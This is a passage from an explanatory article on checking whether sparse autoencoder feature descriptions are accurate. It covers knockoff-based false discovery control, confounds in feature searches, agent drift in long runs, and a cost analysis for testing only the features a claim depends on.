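Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the same rate with artificial copies of features called *knockoffs*. Each copy imitates a real feature's correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the property under study. A classifier receives both the real features and the copies, and a real feature passes only if the classifier gives it more weight than its copy by a sufficient margin. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by that margin indicates how often a feature would pass by chance.

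Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed, so about 13 of them may be false positives. The other three quarters may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. If several features carry the same information, the classifier may give most of the weight to one of them. The false discovery guarantee also assumes that the copies closely imitate the real activations, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, and SAE activations are often exactly zero.

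A feature can respond differently to two groups of texts for a reason other than the one being tested. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched for features specific to five language families. Their statistical search, which corrects for multiple testing and ignores small effects, returned 8,353 candidates. A language model then judged whether each was specific and relevant, and kept 69, less than 1%. Most of the rejected candidates probably did differ between the groups of texts, but for reasons other than the language family. The correction removes differences due to chance, but researchers still need control pairs to find out what caused the others.

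### Correct answers lost in long runs

More testing doesn't always improve a description. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. Its long runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, and it gave its latest findings more weight than important earlier ones. The researchers added tools for saving and retrieving observations. Retrieving these observations before writing the final description consistently improved it.

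Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also acknowledge that their loop may not improve with every round. InterpAgent reduces the risk by keeping earlier hypotheses and ranking them against the new ones. It stops when the leading hypothesis stays the same, its rank barely improves and new negative examples reveal no further errors.

A researcher could also reserve 20 pairs that the agent never sees. If the third version predicts 19 of them correctly and the eighth predicts 14, the researcher keeps the third. The researcher should then measure the published accuracy on another set of pairs, to avoid the selection bias that affects DAFI's scores.

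Stopping early also saves more money than one might expect, because the transcript grows with each call. In the earlier example, halving the calls from 30 to 15 cuts the input to roughly a quarter, from 930,000 tokens to 240,000.

### Testing only the features that matter

A sensible plan is to describe all the features in one pass and test only those on which a claim depends. For example, a researcher who has built a detector of machine-written text from 40 of an SAE's 16,384 features and wants to explain its decisions would test only those 40.

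| Step | 40 features tested | All 16,384 tested |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass descriptions of all features, GPT-6.2 Sol | $36 | $36 |
| Agent, at $1.70 per feature | $68 | $27,900 |
| Checking 20 pairs per feature by hand | $200 | $81,900 |
| Total | about $300 | about $110,000 |

The $300 is worth spending if one-pass descriptions are often wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found faults in 19 of 50 (38%). At that rate, about 15 of the 40 descriptions would be faulty, though with a sample of only 50, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 21. Triage also reduces false findings. If a faulty description has a 5% chance of passing the test, fewer than one of the 15 would pass on average, compared with about 310 if the researcher tested the whole SAE.

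For a single feature, testing pays when

$$p \cdot r \cdot L > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the description is faulty, *r* is the probability that the test finds and corrects the fault, *L* is the loss from relying on a faulty description, and *C* is the cost of the test. With *p* at 0.38, *r* at 0.5 and a cost of $6.70, including the checks by hand, testing pays if a mistake would cost more than about $35. A wrong explanation in a published paper or a safety audit would easily cost that much, while a wrong label on a feature that nobody uses costs nothing.

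The least well-supported number in this calculation is *r*. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored no better than one pass overall, so 0.5 may be too high. If *r* were 0.1, the threshold would rise to about $176. A better agent or better pairs could therefore matter more than a lower price per token.

The researcher may also want to test features whose descriptions look doubtful. EleutherAI suggested in 2024 that researchers describe each feature with two cheap methods and use agents where the descriptions disagree. A second set of one-pass descriptions would cost another $36 here. The comparison would miss errors that both methods share, such as naming a passage's topic when the feature responds to its format.

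Triage is less suitable for claims about what an SAE lacks. If a researcher searches the descriptions for "past tense" and finds three features, the search may have missed others whose descriptions are wrong. Writing pairs for the past tense itself and running them through the whole SAE is better. One run of the model gives the activations of all 16,384 features, so 40 pairs take no more work to write and check for the whole SAE than for one feature. The researcher must then correct for 16,384 comparisons, and can use the rest of the budget on the features that pass.
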